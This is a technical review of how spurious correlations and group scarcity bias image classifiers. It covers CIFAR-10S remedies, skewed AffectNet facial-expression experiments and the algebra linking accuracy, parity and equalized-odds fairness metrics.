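The correlated set from the first section has 9,500 bias-aligned and 500 bias-conflicting images. Shape indicates the correct class in all 10,000 images, so the total gradient towards using shape is roughly the sum of $1-p$ over all of them.

| Stage of training | Confidence in the correct class, bias-aligned | Confidence in the correct class, bias-conflicting | Total gradient towards using shape |
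|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 5,000 |
| The network has learned colour | 95% | 5% | 950 |
| It has also memorised the exceptions | 99% | 99% | 100 |

In the middle row, the bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images contribute 475 each. These contributions add up for shape but cancel for colour, because colour points to the wrong class in the bias-conflicting images. Together, they therefore don't reduce the network's reliance on colour. The numbers are idealised, but experiments support each stage.

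In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) showed that the harm from a spurious correlation depends on how easy the cue is to learn. They coloured handwritten digits so that 99% had the colour assigned to their digit. A network trained to name the digit was right on 50.3% of test images with unrelated colours, against 96.4% for a network trained without the correlation. When they trained a network on such images to name the colour instead, the correlation did almost no harm (99.97% against 100%). For the network trained to name the digit, the loss on bias-aligned images soon fell to nearly zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting images rose before it fell, as the table suggests it would.

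Colour is probably easy to learn because it accounts for much of the variation between images. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that the two directions of greatest variation in another set of coloured digits mostly reflected colour. Greyness is also easy to learn, since every pixel in a grey image has equal red, green and blue values.

Backgrounds behave in the same way. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, trained a network on birds in matching and mismatching surroundings, and recorded its scores for the bird alone and for the background alone. The background scores settled much sooner. In a simplified mathematical model, they proved that the shortcut dominates early training if

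$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1) > \beta^c$$

where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the shortcut and of the genuine features, and $\alpha$ is the share of bias-aligned images. At 95% the factor in brackets is 0.9, so a cue only slightly stronger than the genuine features is enough. At 50% it is zero.

The fading gradient in the middle row is called gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a small demonstration with points in a plane. Shifting the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the two classes, made a network use one coordinate and ignore the other. Longer training and the usual precautions against overfitting did not help.

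Once a network has memorised the exceptions to a shortcut, training no longer pushes it to abandon that shortcut. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on artificial data in which the shortcut had a 90% correlation with the label. When the examples had no random details of their own, the classifier learned the shortcut first, then switched to the genuine feature because of the exceptions. When they did have such details, it used them to memorise the exceptions and kept the shortcut. Photographs are full of such details. Wang and colleagues' standard network also reached zero training loss on CIFAR-10S, so it must have fitted the bias-conflicting images somehow.

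A network that learns the shortcut can still learn the true rule, though. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a two-layer network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast, when the true rule depends on a combination of two inputs and the shortcut depends on one. If bias-conflicting examples become vanishingly rare as the data grow more complex, accuracy on them tends to zero. If their share stays fixed, as in CIFAR-10S, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule as well, without losing the shortcut. This is consistent with the 88.5% average accuracy on CIFAR-10S. Colour also cannot separate the five classes that share a shade, so the gradient towards shape does not shrink as much as in the two-class example.

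### Why the rare grey images did little harm

In CIFAR-10M, a network gains nothing by associating colour with a class. It could still learn too little about grey images, but the difference was only half a point, so this hardly happened, probably because the shape that identifies a ship in colour also identifies it in grey. The grey-only network's 93.0% on colour images shows how well such features carry over from grey to colour, although a network trained on CIFAR-10M needs them to carry over from colour to grey.

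Wang and colleagues also built versions of CIFAR-10S in which the altered images differ more from the rest than grey images do, because they have a quarter of the resolution or come from ImageNet, a different collection of photographs. Like the original, these versions correlate class with image type, so they do not measure the effect of scarcity alone, but they do show how little a network can learn from a few unfamiliar images. Showing the rare images more often during training raised accuracy slightly in the grey version but lowered it from 73.7% to 72.7% in the low-resolution version and from 79.4% to 78.6% in the ImageNet version. Wang and colleagues traced the drop in the ImageNet version to overfitting on the few rare images. A scarce group that looks this different could well fare worse than the grey images in CIFAR-10M.

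### Bias amplification

Studies of CIFAR-10S report one more measure, called bias amplification. Let $\text{Gr}_c$ and $\text{Col}_c$ be the numbers of grey and colour test images that the model assigns to class $c$. Then

$$\text{bias amplification} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\frac{\max(\text{Gr}_c,\text{Col}_c)}{\text{Gr}_c+\text{Col}_c}-0.5$$

where $C$ is the set of classes. The score is 0 if every class receives as many grey images as colour ones, and 0.5 if each class receives only one kind. Standard training on CIFAR-10S scores 0.074. For a class that receives 2,000 images in all, this would mean 1,148 in one shade and 852 in the other.

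The name is misleading here because a share of 57% is far below the 95% in the training data, so the model has weakened the skew rather than amplified it. The formula also ignores whether predictions are correct. Each term equals $|\text{Gr}_c-\text{Col}_c|$ divided by twice the sum of the two counts, which makes the measure a rescaled demographic parity gap. For attributes of people in real portraits, Wang and colleagues use an older version that subtracts the group's actual share of the positive images instead of one half. A negative score then means the predictions are less skewed than the data.

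### Remedies that give some images more weight

The table compares the remedies on CIFAR-10S. The whole row on uncertainty weighting comes from Stone and colleagues. In the other rows, the accuracies and amplification scores come from Wang and colleagues, and the true-positive-rate gaps come from Thong and Snoek.

| Training method | Mean accuracy | True-positive-rate gap | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
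| Standard | 88.5% | 13.1 | 0.074 |
| Oversampling | 89.1% | 12.6 | 0.066 |
| Uncertainty weighting | 89.2% | 12.1 | 0.035 |
| Adversarial, confusion loss | 83.8% | 16.7 | 0.101 |
| Adversarial, gradient reversal | 84.1% | 14.1 | 0.094 |
| Joint class and colour | 90.3% | 7.3 | 0.040 |
| Domain-independent | 92.0% | 1.1 | 0.004 |

Oversampling uses each bias-conflicting image about 19 times as often in training, so colour no longer predicts the class. It helped very little, since repeating the same 250 images per class adds no information. Even this result depended on Wang and colleagues randomly shifting and mirroring the training images, and without this, accuracy with oversampling was 79.2%.

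Uncertainty weighting can emphasise bias-conflicting images without labels showing which images are grey. Stone and colleagues used a Bayesian neural network, which keeps several plausible settings of its weights. The more the predictions from these settings differ for an image, the higher its uncertainty $\sigma$. Training multiplies each image's loss by $(1+\sigma)^\kappa$, where $\kappa$ controls the strength of the effect. Bias-conflicting images made up 5% of CIFAR-10S but 20% of its most uncertain tenth, so high uncertainty is a real but weak sign that an image conflicts with the bias.

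The method halved bias amplification but barely reduced the true-positive-rate gap. The published equalized-odds scores, which average the true-positive-rate and false-positive-rate gaps, imply that the false-positive-rate gap fell from about 1.3 points to 0.3. On CIFAR-10M, accuracy rose to 93.6% in colour and 93.0% in grey. In a follow-up paper, *Implicit Visual Bias Mitigation by Posterior Estimate Sharpening* (2023), Stone, Ravikumar and colleagues acknowledge that the method overfits the images it emphasises, as oversampling does. They also trace the extra uncertainty to the classification layers, not the feature extractor, which fits the idea behind remedies that retrain only the last layer.

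### Removing the attribute from the features

If the features contain no information about colour, the final layer cannot use it. Adversarial training aims to remove that information by adding a second network, the adversary, which is trained to predict from the features whether an image is grey. The feature extractor is trained to make the classifier more accurate and the adversary less accurate. The confusion-loss version trains the extractor to make the adversary assign equal probabilities to grey and colour. The gradient-reversal version changes the extractor's weights in the direction that increases the adversary's error.

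Both versions lowered accuracy to about 84% and increased the measured bias. Because the CIFAR-10S training set is skewed, an adversary could guess an image's colour from its class with 95% accuracy, even if the network recognised all ten classes perfectly and ignored colour. To defeat the adversary, the network would have to discard information about the class. Thong and Snoek likewise say that blurring the distinction between grey and colour alters the class boundaries.

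The removal was also incomplete. Before adversarial training, a simple classifier could distinguish grey from colour images by their features with 99.0% accuracy, and afterwards its accuracy was still 78.2%. With weaker evidence from shapes, the model may have relied on the remaining colour information for more images than before, which would explain the increase in bias.

Other methods estimate the mutual information between the features and the attribute and penalise it directly. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, proved a limit for all methods of this kind. If $Z$ stands for the features,

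$$I(Z;Y) \le I(Z;A) + H(Y\mid A)$$

The information that the features contain about the class is at most their information about the attribute, $I(Z;A)$, plus the uncertainty about the class that remains once the attribute is known. Removing the attribute completely makes the first term zero. In CIFAR-10S the second term is 2.61 bits, but identifying one of ten equally common classes takes 3.32 bits, so features without colour information cannot identify the class of every training image. If the attribute determines the label completely, the second term is also zero, and the classifier can only guess.

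They also trained six methods to recognise blond hair in celebrity portraits after removing every bias-conflicting image from the training set. The methods scored between 63% and 67% on balanced test images, and standard training scored 66%.

Later methods remove information about attributes such as gender with less loss of accuracy, but the removal is still incomplete. In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026), adversarial training against gender information reduced accuracy by between 0.7% and 1.3% and helped only certain classes. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) examines a method that replaces the individual features most informative about race, gender or age. Even after 100 of 512 features were replaced, a simple classifier could predict these attributes from the remaining features almost as well as before.

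Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025) got a more encouraging result in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, which dealt with several shortcuts at once. They trained a separate network to detect each known attribute, then fine-tuned the main classifier with a penalty on any dependence of its loss on the directions those networks had found. On datasets that included celebrity portraits, where makeup and lipstick correlate with sex, this improved worst-group accuracy by up to 8% and halved a multi-attribute measure of bias amplification. The method needs labels for every attribute during training, so it cannot remove a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

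### Using the attribute during training

Joint classification instead has the network predict class and colour together, which gives 20 outputs for CIFAR-10S. Wang and colleagues divided each output by the share of training images with that class and colour, then added the grey and colour results for each class. Suppose the network gives a colour image a probability of 60% for a mostly coloured class and 10% for a mostly grey one. Colour images of these classes make up 9.5% and 0.5% of the training set, respectively. Division gives about 6 and 20, so the prediction changes to the mostly grey class. Accuracy was 90.3% with this correction and 87.3% without it.

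Domain-independent training did best ("domain" is the paper's word for an attribute group). The network has one feature extractor and two final layers, one for grey images and one for colour images. Each training image updates the extractor and only the final layer for its group. Each final layer therefore learns from images that are all grey or all in colour, so it can't use the presence of colour to tell classes apart. At test time, the model adds the two layers' scores for each class and picks the class with the highest total.

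Adding the two layers' scores is essential. Using only the layer that matches the image's shade gave 88.9% accuracy and a bias amplification of 0.069, hardly better than standard training, probably because each layer was trained on 19 times as many images of some classes as of others. The colour layer is biased towards the mostly coloured classes and the grey layer towards the mostly grey ones, so adding their scores roughly cancels these biases and raises accuracy to 92.0%. (Stone and colleagues' table gives 92.9%, apparently a copying error, since both of the papers they compare with report 92.0%.) Even so, the model's 92.4% accuracy on colour images is below the 93.0% of the network trained only on grey ones.

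Thong and Snoek combined separate final layers with a mild form of attribute removal. For each class, they averaged the features of the grey images and of the colour images separately, and found that the differences between these averages pointed mostly in one direction. Subtracting that direction from the features, together with a different way of scoring classes, reduced the true-positive-rate gap to 0.8 points at 91.5% accuracy. There was little left to gain on CIFAR-10S, but on 34 attributes of celebrity portraits, their method reduced the gap from 14.9 points with domain-independent training to 6.7.

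The methods rank differently on the same portrait attributes. For these, Wang and colleagues measured average precision, which summarises how well a model ranks positive images above negative ones. Domain-independent training raised it from 74.7% to 76.3%, but oversampling raised it to 77.6%. The portraits are more numerous and less skewed than the images in CIFAR-10S, so the rare cells hold enough pictures for oversampling to repeat safely.

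Domain-independent training also needs enough images for each final layer. *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation* (2021) tests it on a smaller version of CIFAR-10S. Accuracy on colour images was only 59.3%, and bias amplification was nearly seven times as high as with the full dataset. Joint classification was less accurate, at 41.5%. Adding training objectives that draw more information from the same images raised the domain-independent result to 66.4%.

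## Facial expression data biased in measured steps

CIFAR-10S and CIFAR-10M each have one fixed amount of skew, so they cannot show how a model's bias grows with the skew in its training data. In *Biased Heritage*, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues varied the skew in steps, using photographs of people. Their task was facial expression recognition, classifying each face as angry, disgusted, afraid, happy, sad, surprised or neutral. The photographs came from AffectNet, which was gathered through internet searches and has 282,853 training images labelled with these expressions.

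AffectNet has no gender or race labels, so the researchers estimated both with Kärkkäinen and Joo's FairFace classifier. By these estimates, the dataset is nearly balanced by gender overall, with women making up 50.5% of the faces, but they make up 28% of the angry faces and 60% of the happy ones. The dataset is not balanced by race, since 68% of the faces are White.

### Building the training sets

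The researchers first discarded images until each expression had equally many faces from every group. From this balanced pool they drew training sets in which a target group, either women or White people, had a chosen share $p$. A bias parameter $f$ determines that share:

$$p=\left(\frac{f+1}{2}\right)^{\log_2 k}$$

where $k$ is the number of groups. The target group is absent at $f=-1$, has an equal share at $f=0$, and is the only group at $f=1$. With two genders, $f=0.6$ gives 80% women. The race sets have five groups, because AffectNet had too few Indian and Southeast Asian faces to include. There $f=0$ gives 20% White faces and $f=0.6$ gives 60%, with the other four groups sharing the rest equally.

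The experiment had three conditions. In the scarcity condition, the target group had share $p$ in every expression. In the happy-only condition, it had share $p$ among the happy faces and an equal share among the other expressions. In the two-expression condition, the researchers applied $f$ to the angry faces and $-f$ to the sad ones, so that at one extreme every angry face was a man's and every sad face a woman's. Eleven values of $f$ for each attribute and condition gave 66 kinds of training set. The researchers built three sets of each kind and trained a ResNet-50, a standard image-classification network, on each set. Every network had been pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs.

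Every gender set has about 117,375 images, every race set has about 14,900, and the mix of expressions stays the same, so training-set size does not confound comparisons among the gender sets or among the race sets. Size does confound comparisons between gender and race, and the error rate was 8% higher with the smaller race sets. Because the total is fixed, a gender set with 10% women still contains nearly 12,000 images of women, so most of the gender sets test the effect of a small share rather than a small number.

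### Measuring the skew of each set

The effective number of species, a measure borrowed from ecology, is $e^{H(A)}$, where $H(A)$ is the entropy of the attribute, computed with natural logarithms. It gives the number of equally common groups that would be just as diverse. For a set with 60% White faces and 10% from each of four other groups, the entropy is 1.23 and the effective number is 3.4 out of a possible 5.

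Shannon evenness, the normalised entropy from the first section, is 0.76 for the same set. The two measures diverge when groups are missing, because evenness is calculated only over the groups present. A set that is half White and half Black has the maximum evenness of 1, but an effective number of only 2.

*DSAP* (2023), an earlier paper from the same research group, measures skew by comparing a dataset with an ideal one. If group $a$ makes up a share $p_a$ of the dataset and $q_a$ of the ideal, the difference is $\tfrac12\sum_a|p_a-q_a|$, the share of images that would have to change group to match the ideal. In the example, it is 40%.

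None of these measures involves the expressions. For the association between group and expression, the researchers used Cramér's V:

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2/n}{\min(k-1,\,c-1)}},\qquad \chi^2=\sum_{\text{cells}}\frac{(\text{observed}-\text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of images, $c$ is the number of classes, and the expected counts are those we would see if group and class were independent. Suppose 100 faces comprise 40 angry men, 10 angry women, 10 happy men and 40 happy women. Independence would put 25 in each cell, so $\chi^2 = 4\times 15^2/25 = 36$ and $V=0.6$. $V$ ranges from 0 to 1. For two groups, *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias*, by Dominguez-Catena and colleagues, treats values below 0.1 as weak and values from 0.1 up to 0.3 as medium. AffectNet's own counts give 0.19 for gender.

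Ducher's Z measures the association in a single cell by dividing the excess or shortfall relative to chance by the largest one possible. In the example, 25 of the happy faces would be women by chance and at most 50 could be, so 40 gives a Z of 15/25, or 0.6. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) applied Z to 79,902 faces from LAION-5B, a web-scraped collection used to train image generators, and found values of 0.42 between men and anger and 0.19 between women and happiness. Skews like those in AffectNet therefore seem to be common in web data. But another classifier assigned the expression labels, and if it had learned to associate anger with men, it would have inflated the 0.42.

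The table applies two of the measures to the gender sets at $f=-1$. The values follow from the number of faces in each cell.

| Training set | Faces switched from balance | Effective number | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Scarcity: no women | 58,685 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Happy-only: no happy women | 27,120 | 1.8 | 0.56 |
| Two-expression: no angry women, no sad men | 9,068 | 2.0 | 0.39 |

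### Fairness measures for many classes and groups

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues extended equalized odds and demographic parity to many classes and groups, starting with a table $W^a$ for each group $a$. The entry $W^a_{y\hat y}$ is the share of the group's faces with expression $y$ that the model labels $\hat y$, so each row adds up to 1.

The strict version of equalized odds compares all 49 entries. For each entry it takes the largest difference between any two groups, and then it averages the 49 differences. A looser version averages two things: the true-positive-rate gaps, and the gaps in how each group's mistakes are distributed over the seven predicted expressions. Demographic parity adds up each column before comparing the groups:

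$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_{\hat y}\max_{a,b}\left|\sum_y W^a_{y\hat y}-\sum_y W^b_{y\hat y}\right|$$

Unlike the ordinary demographic parity gap, this one requires correct labels, because the rows of $W$ depend on them. Its advantage is that every expression counts equally, and the score does not rise just because the women in the test photographs smile more often than the men.

Suppose a model recognises 60% of angry men but only 40% of angry women, mislabels 20 percentage points more of the angry women as sad, and otherwise treats both groups alike. The strict version of equalized odds is then 0.4/49, or 0.008. Demographic parity is 0.4/7, or 0.057, because the "angry" and "sad" columns each differ by 0.2.

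The researchers also used three existing metrics. Overall disparity measures how far each group's true-positive rate falls short of the best group's, as a proportion. For the angry faces in the example, that is 1 − 40/60, or 0.33. Combined error variance takes the percentage by which a group's error rates differ from the overall rates and measures how much it varies across expressions. Symmetric distance error measures whether a group's mistakes shift between false positives and false negatives.

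### What the models learned

For gender, most metrics rose furthest in the two-expression condition, less in the happy-only condition and least under scarcity. The order was mostly the same for race, but the scores started higher and changed less. Bias grew fairly steadily with $f$ in the two-expression condition, while in the happy-only condition it grew slowly at first and then sharply near the extremes.

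Across all the sets, Cramér's V had a rank correlation above 0.53 with every model metric, including 0.70 with demographic parity. The representation measures had correlations weaker than 0.15. This gap is exaggerated because two thirds of the sets came from conditions that biased the models in a way representation measures do not capture. Within the scarcity condition alone, overall disparity had a correlation of 0.83 with the DSAP measure of representation. A high rank correlation also does not imply a large effect, since it shows only that two numbers tend to rise together.

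Accuracy also fell. In the gender sets, the error rate rose by up to 5% between $f=0$ and $f=-1$ in both the happy-only and the two-expression conditions. The researchers see this as a challenge to the common assumption that making a model fairer makes it less accurate. But their test set was much less skewed than their most extreme training sets, so a shortcut that helped in training no longer worked in testing. The biased models might well have scored higher on test photographs with the same skew as the training set.

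The claim that correlation does most harm when it affects several expressions also needs some care, because "several" here means two, and neither is the expression used in the happy-only condition. Happy faces are easy to recognise. In the earlier AffectNet runs in *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias*, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found that skew reduced recognition of happy faces only when it was extreme, but reduced recognition of angry faces at any level. Skewing "happy" and "angry" together in opposite directions did not differ significantly from skewing one at a time. Skewing both in the same direction did affect the other expressions, because the model began to overpredict them for the missing gender. The metrics in *Biased Heritage* average over all seven expressions, so two affected expressions also count for more than one. Comparing "angry" alone with "angry" and "sad" together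 would have tested the claim better.

The two-expression sets had the fewest altered images and a lower Cramér's V than the happy-only sets, but they generally produced more biased models. A single association score for the whole dataset is therefore a poor guide to how biased a model trained on it will be.

### Less harm, or harm that the metrics miss

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effect of scarcity. Scarcity may do little harm in this task, or current metrics may miss the harm.

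The second explanation is plausible for demographic parity and combined error variance, which stayed nearly flat while the share of women varied between 20% and 80%. Their flat curves are not evidence that scarcity is harmless, because both metrics are likely to miss its obvious consequence, which is more mistakes on the scarce group on every expression. Demographic parity does not register extra mistakes that cancel out between classes, like those of the model in the first section that guessed on grey images. Combined error variance first subtracts each group's average deviation, so the score is zero if a group's error rates are higher by the same percentage for every expression.

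*Less can be more* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence by reporting the true-positive rates themselves, for gender sets of the same size and the same kind of network. The true-positive rate averaged over the expressions was 6 points lower for women than for men when the training set contained no women, and 7 points lower for men when it contained no men. Skewing a single expression produced gaps of up to 47 points for angry faces and 76 points for neutral ones.

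The two kinds of bias can be compared fairly on angry faces alone, since an average over seven expressions is not directly comparable with the figure for one. With no women in the training set, the model's true-positive rate for angry faces was 24 points lower for women than for men. With no *angry* women but 55,204 women showing other expressions, the gap was 44 points. Both sets had the same 6,962 angry men, so adding women with other expressions nearly doubled the gap.

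The explanation in *Less can be more* is that a model trained only on men can apply what it has learned about men's faces to women. Once women appear with every expression except anger, looking female becomes reliable evidence that a face is not angry, and the model uses it. This is the same contrast as between CIFAR-10M and CIFAR-10S. (The FairFace classifier mistakes the gender of 2% to 8% of faces, so the set "without women" probably contained a few thousand. That makes the 6-point average less impressive, but the comparison for angry faces should survive, since both sets would have contained about the same number of mislabelled angry women.)

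It is less clear how much correlation a model can tolerate. In *Gender Stereotyping Impact in Facial Expression Recognition*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2022) had found gaps of up to 29 points on a smaller dataset, FER+. They had also found a "safety range" of mild skews that did not seem to affect the model. The AffectNet experiments showed no such range. The researchers suspect that the larger training set made the difference, but they had also switched to a different, pretrained network.

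The experiment provides less evidence about the effect of scarcity for race. The test set has 3,488 images. If its racial mix resembles that of the training data, most non-White groups have only about 35 test faces per expression, and a true-positive rate near 50% then has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The largest difference among five such groups would be sizeable even for a perfectly fair model. This noise may partly explain why the race scores started high and hardly changed, and it could hide a modest effect of scarcity.

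An independent experiment on race suggests that the amount of data matters. In *Addressing Racial Bias in Facial Emotion Recognition*, Fan, Xiao and Washington (2023) added faces from one racial group in steps while holding the number from every other group fixed. On AffectNet, with 3,500 faces from each of the other groups, the F1 score (a combination of precision and true-positive rate) for that group stayed around 55% whatever its share. On CAFE, a small collection of children posing expressions, the score rose by an average of 27.2 points as the group approached an equal share. Some of that gain may come from the larger training set. But the CAFE models also had only 20 children from the other groups to learn from, apparently too few to make up for a missing group as AffectNet's thousands of varied faces did.

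## Experiments on which metrics detect which bias

Li and colleagues ran experiments to establish which metrics suit which type of bias. In the facial-expression experiments, two fairness metrics stayed nearly flat while the share of women varied, possibly because neither measures extra mistakes spread over every class. The choice of metric can therefore determine whether a study finds a bias at all. Li and colleagues also set out to show that Type I and Type II bias are unrelated, so that a model can have either one without the other. Their results help in choosing metrics, but under their own definitions, one of the two types cannot occur without the other.

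### Two synthetic classifiers

Each example in the synthetic data has a useful number, $u$, and an attribute, $A$, which is either 1 or −1. The model has a single layer, so it can only separate the two classes with a straight line in the plane of $u$ and $A$. A vertical line applies the same threshold on $u$ to both groups, while a slanted line gives each group its own threshold.

In the scarcity experiment, 1% of the training examples came from a minority group. The majority's values of $u$ clustered around −1 and 1, and the minority's around −2 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each cluster. The model learned a single threshold at $u=0$, which separates the majority's two clusters but cuts through the middle of the minority's upper cluster, much like the threshold in the hypothetical gender classifier described earlier.

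In the correlation experiment, the two groups were the same size and both had clusters at −1 and 1. But 99% of the training examples with $A=1$ were negative, and 99% of those with $A=-1$ were positive. The model learned a slanted line. The test data had equal numbers of positives and negatives in each group.

| Classifier and group | Accuracy | Share predicted positive |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity, majority | 100% | 33.3% |
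| Scarcity, minority | 65.3% | 33.3% |
| Correlation, $A=1$ | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Correlation, $A=-1$ | 86.0% | 64.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the scarcity classifier has Type I bias without Type II, and the correlation classifier Type II without Type I.

The correlation result depends on using accuracy as the only measure of performance. When half of a group is positive, its share of positive predictions is half the sum of its true- and false-positive rates, and its accuracy is half of one plus their difference. Solving for the two rates gives

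$$\text{TPR} = \text{share predicted positive} + \text{accuracy} - \tfrac12$$

$$\text{FPR} = \text{share predicted positive} - \text{accuracy} + \tfrac12$$

This gives a true-positive rate of 72% and a false-positive rate of 0% for $A=1$, and rates of 100% and 29% for $A=-1$, allowing for rounding and sampling error. The model must have placed its thresholds near 0.88 for $A=1$ and −0.88 for $A=-1$, although a threshold of 0 would have separated the classes almost perfectly in both groups. The missed positives in the first group and the false positives in the second lower accuracy by similar amounts. Since the definition of Type I bias covers a gap in any performance measure, the correlation classifier has both biases, like the colour-only rule in the first section.

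The scarcity result has a different problem, which is that the data recipe printed in the preprint does not produce it. As printed, an example is positive whenever $u$ is above 0, whichever group it belongs to. A threshold at 0 then makes no mistakes. Accuracy is 100% in both groups, and the model predicts "positive" for two thirds of one group and one third of the other, which is the reverse of the reported finding. (The printed recipe also makes $A=1$ the rare group, whereas the accompanying text says $A=-1$.)

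The reported figures do follow from a small change. Suppose the upper cluster is the positive class in each group, and positives make up one third of the majority's test examples and two thirds of the minority's. The model then classifies the whole majority correctly and misses half of the minority's positives. It predicts "positive" for one third of each group, and its accuracy on the minority is 67%, close to the reported 65.3%. This is a reconstruction, but it fits the description of the data, in which each group has a different best boundary.

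If the reconstruction is right, the prediction rates are equal only because the difference in base rates happens to offset the model's errors. Positives are twice as common in the minority, where the model finds only half of them. Had half of each group been positive, the same classifier would have predicted "positive" for 50% of the majority and 25% of the minority. That is a demographic parity gap (parity gap for short) of 25 points, which is Type II bias by definition, even though the classifier would still apply the same threshold to everyone.

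### How far the definitions overlap

The same algebra works for any two-class model. Let $p$ be a base rate that both groups share, and let $\Delta\text{TPR}$ and $\Delta\text{FPR}$ be the differences between the groups in true- and false-positive rates, keeping the plus or minus sign. Then

$$\text{parity gap} = \big|\,p\,\Delta\text{TPR} + (1-p)\,\Delta\text{FPR}\,\big|$$

If the parity gap is above zero, at least one of the differences must be too. So wherever base rates are equal, every model with Type II bias also has Type I bias. (With more classes, the argument runs through the confusion matrix, the table of how often a model gives each prediction to each true class. Li and colleagues count that as a performance measure as well.)

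When base rates differ between groups, the definitions, taken literally, allow Type II bias without Type I only in a model that is always right or always wrong. A model without Type I bias must match across groups on every measure, including accuracy and positive predictive value, the share of positive predictions that are correct. Accuracy is the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, weighted by the base rate, so it can match only if the true-positive rate equals the true-negative rate. Positive predictive value rises with the base rate unless the model has no false positives or no true positives. Only a model that is always right or always wrong meets both conditions.

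Type I bias can occur without Type II bias. The hypothetical model that guesses on grey images has an accuracy gap of 50 points and no parity gap, with equal base rates throughout. The synthetic example also shows this, but only with carefully matched base rates.

Despite the overlap, the accuracy gap and the parity gap do measure different things. With $p=\tfrac12$,

$$\text{accuracy gap} = \tfrac12\big|\Delta\text{TPR}-\Delta\text{FPR}\big|, \qquad \text{parity gap} = \tfrac12\big|\Delta\text{TPR}+\Delta\text{FPR}\big|$$

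and the two add up to whichever is larger, $|\Delta\text{TPR}|$ or $|\Delta\text{FPR}|$. If a model predicts a class too readily in one group, both rates rise there and only the parity gap grows. If it is simply worse at telling the classes apart in that group, the true-positive rate falls, the false-positive rate rises, and only the accuracy gap grows.

| Model, with equal base rates of one half | $\Delta$TPR | $\Delta$FPR | Accuracy gap | Parity gap |
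|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses on grey images | +50 | −50 | 50 | 0 |
| Correlation classifier | +28 | +29 | 0 | 29 |
| Scarcity classifier, as reconstructed | +50 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

The scarcity classifier's training data contained no correlation between attribute and label, yet half of its bias appears as a parity gap. A parity gap alone therefore does not prove that a model has learned a correlation.

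### Eight metrics on blond hair

Li and colleagues then trained a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, to recognise blond hair in CelebA's celebrity photographs, with sex as the attribute. For Type I bias, they varied the number of men in the training set and kept the number of women fixed. For Type II bias, they removed every woman without blond hair and every man with it, which left 89,754 images in which sex determined the label. They then added the removed images back in steps. The Type II test set had 720 images, 180 for each combination of sex and hair label. They scored the models on eight metrics and averaged all results over ten runs.

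| Metric | Type it measures, according to Li and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | I |
| Difference in equality of opportunity (true-positive rates) | I |
| Demographic parity distance | II |
| Distance correlation, a measure of statistical dependence | II |
| Mutual information | II |
| Bias amplification | II |
| Divergence between the groups' score distributions | Both |
| Representation-level bias | Both |

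As the number of men grew, accuracy on men rose and the metrics assigned to Type I fell. Accuracy also rose as exceptions to the correlation were added back, while the metrics assigned to Type II fell. These results make sense, but they only partly support assigning each metric to one type, because such a metric should also not change when the other bias does. The true-positive-rate gap can be shown algebraically to respond to both.

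Even with equal numbers of men and women, the model was still more accurate on women. Li and colleagues suspect that blond hair is easier to see when it is long, so the network learned less from the men's photographs. They found a similar gap in census records, where the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. A model trained on data balanced by both sex and income was 85.2% accurate for women and 78.4% accurate for men.

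The most surprising result was that the accuracy gap was close to zero when sex completely determined the label in the training set. Such a set should produce the strongest Type II bias. According to the review, the gap may be small because the model makes arbitrary predictions for both sexes.

Earlier figures from the same group point to a different explanation. In the 2023 experiment on removing attribute information, Li and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same 89,754 images. It was right on 66.1% of balanced test images but only 33.9% of the bias-conflicting half, which implies about 98.3% on the bias-aligned half. Arbitrary predictions would have scored about 50% on each half. The network mostly predicted blond hair for women and other hair for men, though the hair itself had some influence.

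The accuracy gap does not detect this, just as it did not detect the colour-only rule, because each sex has one bias-aligned cell and one bias-conflicting cell. If accuracy is 98% in both bias-aligned cells and 34% in both bias-conflicting cells, each sex averages 66%, so the gap is zero.

The parity gap is large here. On a test set with four equal cells it equals the accuracy on bias-aligned images minus the accuracy on bias-conflicting ones, which in this case is 64 points. If the accuracy gap is near zero, the true-positive-rate gap must also be about 64 points, although the table assigns that metric to Type I. A researcher who reported only the accuracy gap would have judged the model with the strongest shortcut to be nearly fair. (With 180 test images per cell, a rate near 34% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so small differences on this test set mean little.)

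### When base rates differ

All of this assumes test data with equal base rates. Researchers can construct such data, but base rates in real-world data usually differ. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, describe a hypothetical bank with 6,000 mortgage applicants with long careers, a third of whom will repay on time, and 2,000 young applicants, a tenth of whom will. A perfect predictor selects 33% of the older group and 10% of the younger, which is a parity gap of 23 points. In the census data that Li and colleagues used, 30.4% of the men and 10.9% of the women earned more than $50,000, so perfect predictions would have a gap of 19.5 points and count as Type II bias.

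For any model with the same true- and false-positive rates in both groups,

$$\text{parity gap} = |p_a-p_b|\cdot|\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}|$$

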